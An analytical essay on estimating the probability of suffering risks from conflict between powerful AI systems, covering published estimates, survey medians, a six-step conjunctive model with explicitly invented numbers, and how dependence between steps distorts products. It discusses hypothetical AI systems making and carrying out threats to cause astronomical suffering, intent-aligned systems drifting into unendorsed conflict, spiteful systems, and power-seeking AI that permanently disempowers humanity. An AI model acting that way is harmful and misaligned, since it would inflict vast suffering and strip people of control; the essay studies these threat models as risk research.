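Paul Christiano came closest, in the 2017 LessWrong discussion. Another commenter had argued that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an existential catastrophe but not a million times less likely. Christiano guessed that "the probability is ~100x lower" and that the available ways to reduce s-risks were perhaps ten times less effective. He didn't write what the probability was lower than, but he almost certainly meant the probability of an existential catastrophe, since he was answering a comparison with one.

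If both of his guesses are right, work on s-risks does more good than work on existential risks only if an s-risk is more than 1,000 times as bad as an existential risk. Christiano agreed that someone who thought it was a million times as bad should mainly worry about s-risks, but he didn't think so himself.

It is less clear which s-risks he was counting. In the same comment he wrote that even someone who cares only about suffering should ignore everything except deliberately maximised suffering, and he saw conflict as almost the only plausible route to that. His guess is nearly an estimate for conflict if it covers only that kind of suffering, but if it covers all s-risks, the figure for conflict is lower than his guess.

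Others thought s-risks were much more likely than that. Max Daniel argued in a 2017 talk in Boston that they are "not much more unlikely than AI-related extinction risk", which is close to Sotala and Gloor's view. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, but he gives no ratio. Since he is writing only about the worst cases, he could agree with either Daniel or Christiano about s-risks as a whole.

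In a LessWrong discussion, someone who favours work on s-risks lists common objections to it. One is that s-risks are a tenth as likely as extinction and so are not a priority. The same person's own "wild guess" is a tenth of the probability that several AI systems become powerful at about the same time, which comes to 5% if that probability is 50%.

The objection doesn't trouble the person because, leaving probabilities aside, they consider work on s-risks 10^12 times as valuable as other work on existential risks. A factor of ten hardly matters next to a number that large, but the number then needs a much better defence than the probability does.

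Other sources give no numbers. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) describes s-risks as plausible events whose probability may not be negligible. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists them as an emerging priority, separate from core problems such as loss of control over AI and engineered pandemics. This ranking can't be converted into a probability, because a problem's priority also depends on how much people can do about it and how many already work on it.

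### Estimates for other events

Some published figures on future suffering are not estimates of s-risks. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011, last updated 2019) estimates a probability of about 70% that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces, assuming humans or their descendants do colonise space. He leaves happiness out of the comparison, so a vast and mostly happy civilisation could meet his condition just by having more people with ordinary troubles.

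Most of the suffering he has in mind is incidental. He worries about settlers who spread wild animals to other planets, scientists who simulate evolution, and programs that might feel pain as they work. He also suggests that AI systems at war might simulate huge numbers of possible battles, in enough detail for the simulated fighters to suffer. That suffering would come from conflict but wouldn't require a threat, so it falls outside the six steps.

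Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability someone gives. In an online exchange about Tomasik's estimate, one person gave a 99% probability that colonisation would increase the amount of suffering, but only a 1% probability that it would create more suffering than happiness. Someone who was apparently Tomasik replied that he might put the second probability slightly below 50%.

Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chances of events that could lead to an existential catastrophe. Four forecasters put the chance of a third world war at 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%, which the group combined into a geometric mean of 15%. One of them reasoned from the chance that a war between great powers would kill at least ten million people. Such a war could happen without any AI system making a threat, and it would cause far less than astronomical suffering.

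In August 2020, 75 AI safety and governance researchers answered a survey that was published in 2021. The organisers had written to 135 researchers, including some at CLR. They asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%. One scenario was called "war", and its figure is easy to misread because it is conditional on the catastrophe having happened.

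Multiplying the figure for war by someone's probability of catastrophe would not give the risk from AI conflict. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the result would be about 3%, but this would be a rough estimate for a different disaster. The survey defined the scenario as a war between humans that developments in AI had made worse, and the people fighting it could use nuclear or other weapons. The catastrophe could also be extinction, with no suffering afterwards.

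The researchers also disagreed more than the medians show. For every scenario in the survey, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more. The researchers rated their confidence on a scale from 0 (answered at random) to 6 (completely certain), and the median rating was 2.

### From a ratio to a probability

To turn Christiano's ratio into a probability, we need the probability of the event he compared s-risks with. Estimates of this differ widely between recent surveys.

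In February 2026, before a summit for people who work on existential risk, 59 attendees answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full set ranged from 5% to 95%. A hundredth of the median is 0.25%, or 1 in 400.

Rose Hadshar reports much lower figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions. They debated the questions in teams and wrote out their reasons. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts'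 median was 3%. A hundredth of the superforecasters' figure is 0.0038%, or about 1 in 26,000.

The tournament rewarded long-range forecasts by "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict what the other participants will answer. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best had a median of only 0.088%. Their success may reflect how well they know their colleagues, so it is a weak reason to trust low estimates. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts with each other, and they beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. No one will be able to check their accuracy about 2100 for a long time.

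| Event and group | Median | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, summit attendees (2026) | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, AI experts (2022) | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, superforecasters (2022) | 0.38% | 0.038% | 0.0038% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores (2022) | 0.088% | 0.0088% | 0.00088% |

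Replacing one tenth with one hundredth changes the result by a factor of 10, and moving from the top row to the bottom row changes it by a factor of more than 280. Individual estimates differ even more than these medians. Hadshar lists AI risk estimates ranging from Fodor's 0.0005% for extinction by 2120 to Toby Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe by the same year. A hundredth of Fodor's figure is 1 in 20 million, while a hundredth of Ord's is 1 in 1,000.

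### Why the bases differ

The groups answered different questions. The tournament's question covered only outcomes in which AI kills everyone or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The summit's question covered any cause and included futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. One attendee put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

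The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks literal human extinction is only about 25% likely if AI systems take over. If the summit's 25% referred entirely to AI takeovers, his estimate would imply about a 6% chance of extinction, and a hundredth of that is 0.06%. The result therefore differs by a factor of four depending on whether takeover or extinction is the base, even if everyone agrees about how likely each is.

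The results also depend on who was asked. The organisers invited people who already work on existential risk, most of whom presumably do so because they consider it high. One critic thought the invited group represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and also objected that attendees had received memos from some of the group's most central members. An organiser replied that many had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

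The superforecasters had less reason to exaggerate the danger, but they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey, respondents' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. When they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median for human extinction rose to 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. A hundredth of these figures is 0.01% and 0.03%. Someone who now considers AGI by 2070 nearly certain should therefore not use the 0.38%, even if they trust superforecasters most.

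The increase from 1% to 3% points to another problem with these bases. Nearly all end in 2100 or soon after, but a threatener might carry out its threat much later. A base for s-risks would ideally have no end date, but no panel has given such a base.

We could avoid mixing different people's opinions by using Christiano's own estimate as the base. AI Impacts records that in 2019 he estimated that failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation. That loss could come from a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. If we treat it as a 10% probability of catastrophe, his ratio gives 0.1%. He gave this estimate two years after the ratio and may have changed his mind in between.

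A more basic problem is that all of these calculations treat s-risks as a fixed fraction of existential risk, but s-risks are not a subset of it. A mostly happy future, like the one in Gloor's example, can contain astronomical suffering without any existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophes also differ in whether they leave AI conflict possible. A pandemic that killed everyone would end the AI race on Earth, while AI systems that killed all humans could still threaten each other. Some forecasters in the tournament argued that AI systems might fight over resources and kill humanity as collateral damage, so part of the extinction figure may come from AI conflict that involves no threat of suffering.

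A person who raises their estimate of extinction therefore doesn't have to raise their estimate of s-risks by the same factor. If the superforecasters thought s-risks were a tenth as likely as AI extinction, and the summit attendees thought they were a thousandth as likely, the two groups would put s-risks at 0.038% and 0.025%, even though their extinction estimates differ by a factor of 66. Multiplying one group's extinction estimate by someone else's ratio may give a number that nobody believes.

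Even the highest figure in the table's last column, 0.25%, would appear as roughly zero in many summaries. For example, Nate Soares published rough probabilities in 2022 for seven kinds of future, from "strong utopia" to "strong dystopia", and the accompanying tables show any probability between 0 and 0.5% as "~0". This rounding is sensible for off-the-cuff guesses, but it hides the difference between 1 in 400 and 1 in 26,000, which matters if the stakes are astronomical.

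A low probability also doesn't determine how much effort a risk deserves. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among risks to human survival, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though they thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

### An example with six numbers

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps at least keeps to a single scenario. The middle column of this table contains invented conditional probabilities. The other columns show each one halved or doubled, with a limit of 100%.

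| Step | All halved | Illustration | All doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several powerful AI systems exist | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| At least one cares about suffering | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| A threatener chooses suffering as its threat | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Bargaining fails | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| The threatener carries out the threat | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| The suffering is astronomical | 10% | 20% | 40% |
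| **All six** | **0.0014%** | **0.09%** | **4.8%** |

The illustration works out as

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0009

or about 1 in 1,100. Halving six factors divides the product by 2^6, which is 64, and gives about 1 in 71,000. Doubling them would multiply it by 64 and give 5.8%, but 60% can't double, so the limit reduces the result to 4.8%. The highest result is about 3,400 times the lowest.

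No single change in the halved column would look unreasonable. People could easily disagree about whether bargaining fails 5% or 10% of the time, since no one has observed AI systems of this kind bargaining. The doubled column is less reasonable because three of its steps have a probability of 100%.

A fairer test is to change each step's odds, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Doubling the odds turns 50% into 67% and 10% into 18%, and it never raises an uncertain step to 100%. Doubling the odds of every step raises the product to 0.93%, about ten times the original figure, and halving them lowers it to 0.0049%, about an eighteenth of the original. The highest result is still about 190 times the lowest.

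The 0.09% in the middle column lies between the 0.25% and 0.0038% obtained by applying Christiano's ratio to the summit and superforecaster medians. This agreement isn't evidence for any of the figures, because the six inputs are invented and small changes to them would have produced a different answer. Six equal factors would each have to be about 37% to give 0.25%, and about 18% to give 0.0038%, so switching from the summit median to the superforecaster median has almost exactly the same effect as halving the probability of every step.

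The steps also show how much a direct guess assumes. If s-risks are a tenth as likely as a world with several powerful AI systems, and they all come from threats, the last five steps have to multiply to 10%, an average of about 63% each. In the illustration they multiply to only 0.18%. Someone who accepts the wild guess of a tenth would have to believe either that threats of suffering are usually made, refused and carried out on an enormous scale, or that most s-risks come from something other than threats.

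The product reaches 0.0014% or 4.8% only if all six estimates are wrong in the same direction. If each is equally likely to be twice as high or half as high as it should be, and the errors are unrelated, the chance of this is 1 in 32. There is a 78% chance that enough errors cancel out to leave the product within a factor of four of the right answer, ignoring the 100% limit on probabilities. But the errors may well be related. For example, someone who overestimates how well AI systems can inspect each other's plans could underestimate both the chance that bargaining fails and how often a threatener acts to protect its reputation.

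## Whether the steps rise and fall together

The steps may also share causes, which adds to the difficulty created by related errors. For example, a race that leaves AI developers no time to build trust could make bargaining more likely to fail and a threatener more likely to act after a refusal. Anyone who multiplies the six probabilities has to allow for these shared causes.

The chain rule is exact if each factor is conditional on the earlier steps. Estimating each step for an average world and then multiplying the results introduces error, because a world in which the earlier steps have happened is unlikely to be average. For example, to estimate how likely a threatener is to act after a refusal, we have to consider what the world would probably be like if two powerful systems had already failed to settle, although both had good reason to.

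### Giving each step a probability of its own

To measure this error, we need to compare a step's overall probability with its probability after the earlier steps. Some steps don't have an overall probability that is separate from the earlier ones. For example, a threat has to be made before anyone can execute it, so the overall probability of an executed threat already includes the probability that someone makes a threat and the target refuses. Multiplying all three together would count the earlier steps twice.

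We can avoid this by restating each step as a standing condition, which can be true of a world even if nobody ever makes a threat there. A glass can be fragile even if nobody drops it. The six conditions are then:

1. Several powerful AI systems exist and none can impose its will on the others.
2. At least one of them cares about suffering.
3. A system that wanted a concession from a caring target would threaten it with suffering.
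4. Bargaining between powerful systems would fail.
5. A threatener would carry out a refused threat.
6. An executed threat would create astronomical suffering.

In a world with a singleton, the last four conditions describe what would happen if it had rivals. This is hard to judge, but it is a meaningful question, so we can now ask whether two conditions tend to hold in the same worlds.

### A shared cause that makes the product too low

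Suppose, using invented numbers, that one world in five is bad at coordination. In such a world, bargaining fails with probability 0.6, and a threatener carries out a refused threat with probability 0.6. In every other world, both probabilities are 0.05. Within each kind of world, the two events are independent.

Averaged over all worlds, each condition has a probability of

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16

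Someone who multiplies the averages gets 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256, or about 2.6%. But the true probability that both conditions hold is

0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.074

or 7.4%, which is almost three times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the worlds that are bad at coordination.

The chain rule gives the same answer if we use it properly. Bargaining fails in 16% of all cases, and 12 of those 16 percentage points come from the bad worlds. Learning that bargaining has failed therefore raises the probability of being in a bad world from 20% to 75%. The threatener then acts with probability

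0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.4625

and 0.16 × 0.4625 is 0.074. The naive calculation used 16% for the last factor when it should have used 46%.

The 20% can describe our uncertainty about something that is already settled. The nature of advanced AI systems may already determine whether they will be bad at coordination, even though we don't know the answer. The arithmetic is the same as if chance had yet to decide, so a person's related errors have the same effect as shared causes in the world. If a bargain fails, an optimist should doubt their whole picture of AI bargaining as well as that one forecast.

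The error grows quickly with the number of steps that share the cause. The table extends the example to more conditions, each with a probability of 0.6 in the bad worlds and 0.05 elsewhere.

| Conditions that share the cause | Product of the averages | True probability | True probability divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.56% | 7.4% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.41% | 4.3% | 11 |
| 4 | 0.066% | 2.6% | 40 |

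Marco Grossi found a similar problem in the model by Cappelen and colleagues, where catastrophe happens only if all four layers of protection fail. They compare their layers to two boat companies that might each rescue someone from a desert island. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi adds that the second company might hear about the castaway from one of the first company's boats. If the first company sends nobody because it has no boat nearby, the second becomes less likely to come. He contrasts this with some protections against Covid, where closing a border doesn't affect how often people wash their hands.

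Someone who knows nothing about the four layers might give each a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, which makes the probability of catastrophe 6.25%. But people may need AI systems to help them oversee other powerful AI systems, which is safe only if the helpers are aligned. Grossi supposes that half of oversight's chance of success comes from methods that rely on aligned AI. If alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25% chance of success, and the probability of catastrophe rises to about 9.4%, an increase of half, although he gives it as roughly 33%. He then counts a ban on powerful AI as another, cruder method of oversight. If the three kinds of method contribute equally to oversight's chance of success and two have already failed, the probability of catastrophe rises to 10.4%.

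These figures depend on dividing probability equally between options when there is no reason to think one more likely than another, a principle Grossi acknowledges is controversial. Anyone who already allowed for alignment failure when choosing 50% also doesn't need the correction. His example is most useful as a warning that people can use the right formula but still put in figures for an average world.

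### A link that makes the product too high

Dependence can also work in the sceptic's favour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system that cares about suffering exists with probability 0.5. If it exists, bargaining would fail with probability 0.05, because the developers who made it care about suffering also made it good at reaching agreements. Otherwise, the probability of failure would be 0.25.

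The average probability of failure is 0.15, so treating the steps as independent gives 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a third as high, because most failed bargains in this example happen between systems that don't care about suffering, and threatening them with it is useless.

One formula covers both examples. Let *q* be the probability of some shared cause, such as bad coordination or skilful developers. Let *a* and *b* be the average probabilities of two conditions that are independent once we know whether the cause is present. Write *a₁* and *b₁* for their probabilities when it is present and *a₀* and *b₀* for their probabilities when it is absent. Then

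P(both) = a × b + q(1 − q)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀)

If the cause moves both conditions in the same direction, the last term is positive and the naive product is too low. If it raises one and lowers the other, the term is negative and the product is too high. In the coordination example the term is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.048. In the alignment example it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × (−0.2), or −0.05.

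A cause matters most when it is neither very rare nor nearly certain and changes both conditions a lot. If everyone already knew that advanced AI systems would be bad at coordination, *q* would be 1 and the correction would disappear, because the averages would already describe that world.

### How far wrong the product can be

Even without any information about dependence, the separate probabilities limit the joint one. Several conditions can't all hold more often than the least likely of them does. There is also a lower limit, because the probability that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of failing. For *n* conditions with probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, the joint probability lies between

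max(0, p₁ + ... + pₙ − (n − 1)) and min(p₁, ..., pₙ)

Suppose the six illustrative factors that gave a product of 0.09% were averages rather than conditional probabilities. The lower limit on the joint probability would be 0, because the factors add up to 2.2, which is less than 5. The upper limit would be 10%, because the smallest factor is 0.1. The probability would reach 10% if every world in which bargaining fails also met the other five conditions. It would be 0 if, for instance, bargaining failed only in worlds where nobody cared about suffering.

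With six steps, the lower limit rises above 0 only if their average probability is more than five sixths, or about 83%. Nobody is likely to be that confident about all six, so the separate probabilities alone can't show that the scenario has a substantial chance. They also can't show that its chance is negligible, unless at least one of them is tiny. A sceptic who wants a very small joint probability from six moderate ones therefore needs an argument about how the steps are related.

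### Haste, distrust and weak institutions

*Risk factors for s-risks* lists four broad factors: advanced technology, too little effort to prevent s-risks, inadequate security and law enforcement, and strongly divergent or polarised values. These are the best candidates for causes that raise the probabilities of several steps together.

An arms race is one reason people might make too little effort. It gives developers an incentive to neglect safety, and in the worst case it leads to escalating conflict between them. A developer in a hurry may release a system that can't prove its intentions, which makes bargaining more likely to fail. The developer may also let the system make commitments that nobody has examined properly, which makes it more likely to carry out a threat it should have abandoned. A close race also tends to leave several powerful systems, so a race might raise three of the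 six probabilities.

Polarisation could make several of the steps more likely at once. Parties with very different values are more likely to include one that hates suffering and one that is indifferent to it, and threats to cause suffering are most effective when the second threatens the first. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, divergent values also make compromise harder and increase the risk that some actors want to hurt others out of hatred or vengeance, which would make threats more likely to be carried out.

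Weak institutions matter for similar reasons. A court or treaty organisation that can enforce agreements makes them safer to accept, and if it can also punish threats, it makes them riskier to carry out. Enforcement may be especially difficult between powers that can all defend themselves well, because retaliation would not deter any of them from creating suffering at home. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this situation fairly plausible if several powers spread through the universe, because they would be far apart. Expansion might therefore make a threatener more willing to act while also making the possible scale of suffering astronomical.

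*Risk factors for s-risks* also guesses that a world with all four factors is more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because a society that works well in some respects can partly compensate for its faults in others. For example, a basic rule against deliberately harming others, or threatening to, might prevent the worst outcomes even in a polarised world. This claim is about how bad the factors are in combination, and it could be true even if they almost never occur together. It supports the idea that the scenario needs several things to go wrong, but it isn't evidence that one failure makes the others more likely. The arguments about arms races and polarisation do provide such evidence, because each gives a single cause for several failures.

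A failed attempt at caution could also link the steps. Grossi imagines that an alarming accident leads governments to try to ban powerful AI. Research loses its funding, but someone still builds such a system, largely by letting AI improve itself. By then, the methods for controlling it are out of date. He compares this with nuclear power, where accidents may have led countries to halt research that would have produced safer reactors. Similarly, governments that relied on a treaty to prevent rival superintelligences might do little work on how such systems could bargain safely. If the treaty then collapsed, the world would have several powerful systems and few ways to prevent conflict between them.

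Early commitments are harder to assess. In a commitment race, systems bind themselves before they know enough about each other, so bargaining is more likely to fail and the threatener can't easily back down. But if the target learns about the commitment in time and can still give way, it may seldom refuse a threatener that is certain to act. Early commitments therefore make both failed bargaining and a carried-out threat more likely mainly when both sides bind themselves in ignorance, which we would expect in a world where systems act hastily and distrust each other.

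### When aligned systems still fight

The link between concern for suffering and good bargaining depends on alignment. Developers who can make an AI system do what its overseers want can probably also keep it from being spiteful or reckless. If the overseers care about suffering, their system is a possible target for threats to cause suffering, but it should also try hard to avoid a war they would hate.

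Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni examined how far this protection goes. They asked how AI systems that are intent-aligned, meaning that each tries to do what its overseers want, could still end up in a conflict that the overseers would not have endorsed. Whether a conflict is endorsed depends on the overseers' judgement on reflection at the time they deployed the system, so a war that an overseer approved later in a panic could still be "unendorsed".

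They answered with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In theirs, an unendorsed conflict needs two things:

- The AI system lacks some ability it needs to cooperate, or it misunderstands what its overseers want in matters of cooperation.
- Consulting the overseers doesn't prevent the conflict.

A system could lack an ability, such as judging a rival's strategy well or making a credible promise. It could also misunderstand its overseers, by underestimating how much they would hate a particular war or misjudging how they would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem. Asking the overseers before doing anything irreversible would correct many of these mistakes. Asking wouldn't help if events moved too fast for human advice, or if the system had already made a commitment it couldn't cancel.

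The same problem of dependence appears inside the tree. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of lacking an important ability and, independently, a 10% chance of misunderstanding its overseers. The chance of at least one of these faults is then 19%. If consultation fails to prevent a conflict 20% of the time, the probability of an unendorsed conflict is 0.19 × 0.2, or 3.8%. But haste could both cause the fault and prevent the consultation. If consultation fails 80% of the time when a fault exists, the probability rises to about 15%. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how intent alignment could give much less protection in a rushed world than in a calm one.

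The tree also leaves out conflicts that the overseers do want. An AI system that faithfully serves an aggressive government may threaten and fight on its behalf, and better alignment wouldn't make it more peaceful.

Misaligned systems aren't necessarily bad at avoiding conflict. Clifton and his co-authors point out that rewarding systems for beating each other can make them spiteful, and that developers could stop doing this even if they didn't know how to align the systems or predict what goals they would learn. If this and similar measures reduced the probability of failure without a caring system from 0.25 to 0.1 in the earlier example, the naive product would be 0.0375. The true figure would still be 0.025, so the product would be too high by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3.

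Partial alignment is another complication, because developers may learn how to give a system some concern for suffering before they learn how to make it bargain well. The next table uses invented probabilities for three levels of alignment and assumes that the two conditions are independent within each level.

| Alignment | A caring system exists | Bargaining would fail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
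| Poor | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Partial | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Good | 100% | 5% | 5% |

If the three levels are equally likely, the true average is 7.8%, but multiplying the separate averages gives 10.6%. This is still too high, but by much less than in the simpler example. Progress from poor to partial alignment makes the dangerous combination more likely, while further progress makes it less likely. The sceptic's argument from alignment is therefore strongest if developers are likely to reach the last row.

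### Technology for suffering and for agreements

Astronomical suffering requires very advanced technology, and a civilisation that has it should also have better ways to avoid conflict. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, which would remove one of the main obstacles to trade between parties that don't trust each other. Huge numbers of AI delegates could also search for agreements at very low cost. Bargaining may therefore be less likely to fail in the worlds where a threatener could do the most harm.

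The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that s-risks depend mostly on what happens after technological maturity, when every possible technology exists. If so, the means of verifying promises will exist by then. The order in which technologies arrive still matters, because systems that have already made incompatible commitments may not be free to use those means.

But a threatener could also sign an unbreakable contract to carry out its threat, so advanced technology might make bargains fail less often but make threats more certain to be carried out when they do. Forethought's essay presents contracts as a reason for hope and threats as a reason for worry, but doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

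### Which direction is more likely

These links could all be real at once, and one cause can make some steps more likely and others less likely. Haste probably makes bargains more likely to fail and threats more likely to be carried out. But hasty developers are also less likely to build a system that cares about suffering, and an early conflict would probably come before anyone has the resources to threaten astronomical suffering.

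To add these effects to the coordination example, suppose that the one bad world in five is bad because of haste. A caring system exists with probability 30% in the hasty worlds and 55% elsewhere, so the average is still 50%. An executed threat would cause astronomical suffering with probability 10% in the hasty worlds and 22.5% elsewhere, an average of 20%. Within each kind of world, the conditions are independent.

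| Conditions included | Product of the averages | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining fails and the threatener acts | 2.56% | 7.4% |
| The same, and a caring system exists | 1.28% | 2.27% |
| The same, and the suffering is astronomical | 0.256% | 0.241% |

The product is far too low for the first two conditions but almost exactly right for all four together. The numbers are invented, so this is a coincidence, but it shows that strong links between steps don't always produce a large error in the total.

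The lower probability of a caring system isn't enough by itself to cancel the effect of haste. That probability would have to fall to about 16% in the hasty worlds, which seems low because the second step needs only one caring system, and even a partly aligned one could be a target. Humans who still control an AI system would also bring their own concern for suffering.

Scale makes more difference. If an executed threat is as likely to be astronomical in a hasty world as anywhere else, the true probability in the last row becomes 0.454%, nearly twice the product. The likelihoods could be equal if early commitments last until the systems that made them control many stars. Even if one system eventually takes over, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects the agents of the earlier multipolar world to shape it, so it might inherit their commitments. But if most early commitments lapse or the systems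 that made them don't survive, haste will mainly cause conflicts that are terrible but too small to count as s-risks.

The arguments for a shared cause are strongest for bargaining failure and execution, because haste, distrust and weak institutions plausibly make both more likely. Multiplying average figures for those two steps will therefore probably give too low an answer. For the whole list, the direction of the error is much less certain, because the opposing links involve concern for suffering and scale, and nobody has measured any of them. An error of a factor of two or three in either direction seems easy to believe. A factor of 40 would require something like a single cause that strongly raises four of the probabilities without lowering the rest.

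Uncertainty about the direction still raises the overall estimate somewhat. Suppose someone starts with a product of 0.09% and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be three times as high or a third as high. Their probability should be the average of 0.27% and 0.03%, which is 0.15%. This is higher than 0.09% because the possible increase is larger than the possible decrease.

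## What a list of steps leaves out or distorts

A list of steps can give a misleading answer even when it accounts for all the ways the steps depend on each other. The writer chooses how finely to divide the event, which route to describe, and whether each probability refers to one encounter or the whole future. These choices can change the result as much as the probabilities do.

### Dividing an event too finely

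Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a mistake that can make almost anything look improbable. A person divides an event into many stages, gives each a reasonable-sounding probability and multiplies them. Most people hesitate to give very high probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the final estimate, even if it was practically certain to happen.

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, gives an example in which the right probability of a claim is 90% and someone divides the claim into 24 parts that all have to be true. If they give each part 95%, the product is only 29%. They would have to give each part 99.6% to reach 90%, which sounds overconfident but would be correct here.

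Critics have raised this objection against the best-known conjunctive estimate of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, using six premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are very capable, make plans and understand how power works (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%, given the first premise).
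3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%, given the first two).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

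The first three figures multiply to about 21%, and the remaining premises reduce this to roughly 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a 5% estimate implies 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen, which seemed far too high to him. He suspected that the multiple-stage fallacy explained their disagreement. Another commenter answered that a very specific event and its absence aren't symmetrical, because most things as specific as "humans build an AI that permanently disempowers them" never happen. The conflict scenario is at least as specific, so its sceptics can give the same answer.

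A survey gives a little evidence about the size of the effect. For the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for six conditional probabilities similar to Carlsmith's, and for a direct estimate of the chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. The average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%. For the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

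The product is lower in both groups, as Yudkowsky would expect, but only by about a fifth in one and a quarter in the other. These respondents were fairly willing to give high probabilities, since their average for one step was 97%. They may also have adjusted their direct estimate to fit their other answers, and the survey doesn't show which method is more accurate.

The main reply to Yudkowsky is that people who don't write down the steps tend to make the opposite mistake. As Carlsmith says, an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and some events do need many conditions. One forecaster in the forum discussion said that people tend to overestimate the chance of something dramatic happening, and that asking how likely each stage is, given the one before, usually lowers their estimate. But the longest chain he could remember using had four steps, not six.

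This seems right for AI conflict. Someone who hears only "AI systems might carry out terrible threats" may picture two hostile machines and forget that the target has to care about suffering, or that the threatener gains nothing by acting after a refusal. A commenter below the dialogue also defends multiplying the probabilities of the stages, because the chain rule is true. According to the commenter, the mistakes are treating an optional stage as necessary and forgetting how much the earlier stages, if they happened, should change one's estimates for the later ones.

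Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also make an estimate too high. Suppose the correct probabilities for the six steps of the conflict scenario were 95%, 95%, 50%, 2%, 50% and 20% (all invented). Their product is 0.09%. Someone who never goes above 90% or below 10% would use 90%, 90%, 50%, 10%, 50% and 20%, which multiply to 0.4%, more than four times the correct figure. If capable AI systems almost never fail to reach a bargain, as many sceptics believe, this reluctance makes the scenario look more likely than it is.

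We can partly check for both errors by estimating the same scenario with fewer steps. Carlsmith did this in an appendix, where he also rephrased the premises to describe things going well. In the conflict scenario, we could merge the fourth and fifth steps and ask how often a threat of suffering is carried out. If someone gives bargaining a 10% chance of failing, and the threat a 50% chance of being carried out when it does, their answer should be 5%. If they say 20% instead, their estimates are inconsistent and they need to revise at least one of them.

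### Routes that skip a step

Carlsmith describes his 5% figure as a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power even if some of his six premises were false. Developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. The forum critic objected that Carlsmith treated 5% as roughly the whole risk from power-seeking AI, although it covers only scenarios that meet all six premises. Carlsmith had already said that he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for other scenarios. The addition is small because his premises are broad. If he learned that one of them was false, he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century.

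The six steps of the conflict scenario are much narrower, and several routes to astronomical suffering avoid some of them.

| Route | Steps it can skip | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Spite | All but the last | A powerful system that values harm for its own sake |
| Retribution without a threat | The third, fourth and fifth | A system that punishes an opponent for something it has already done |
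| Near miss in alignment | All but the last | A powerful system with a distorted version of human values |
| Threat against humans | The first | People who still control something that a single AI system wants |

A threat against humans is probably the least important of these for suffering on an astronomical scale, because a system with the resources of many stars would hardly need anything from people on Earth. Spite and near misses don't depend on such a need. A spiteful singleton, for example, could create astronomical suffering without having a rival, making a demand or being refused.

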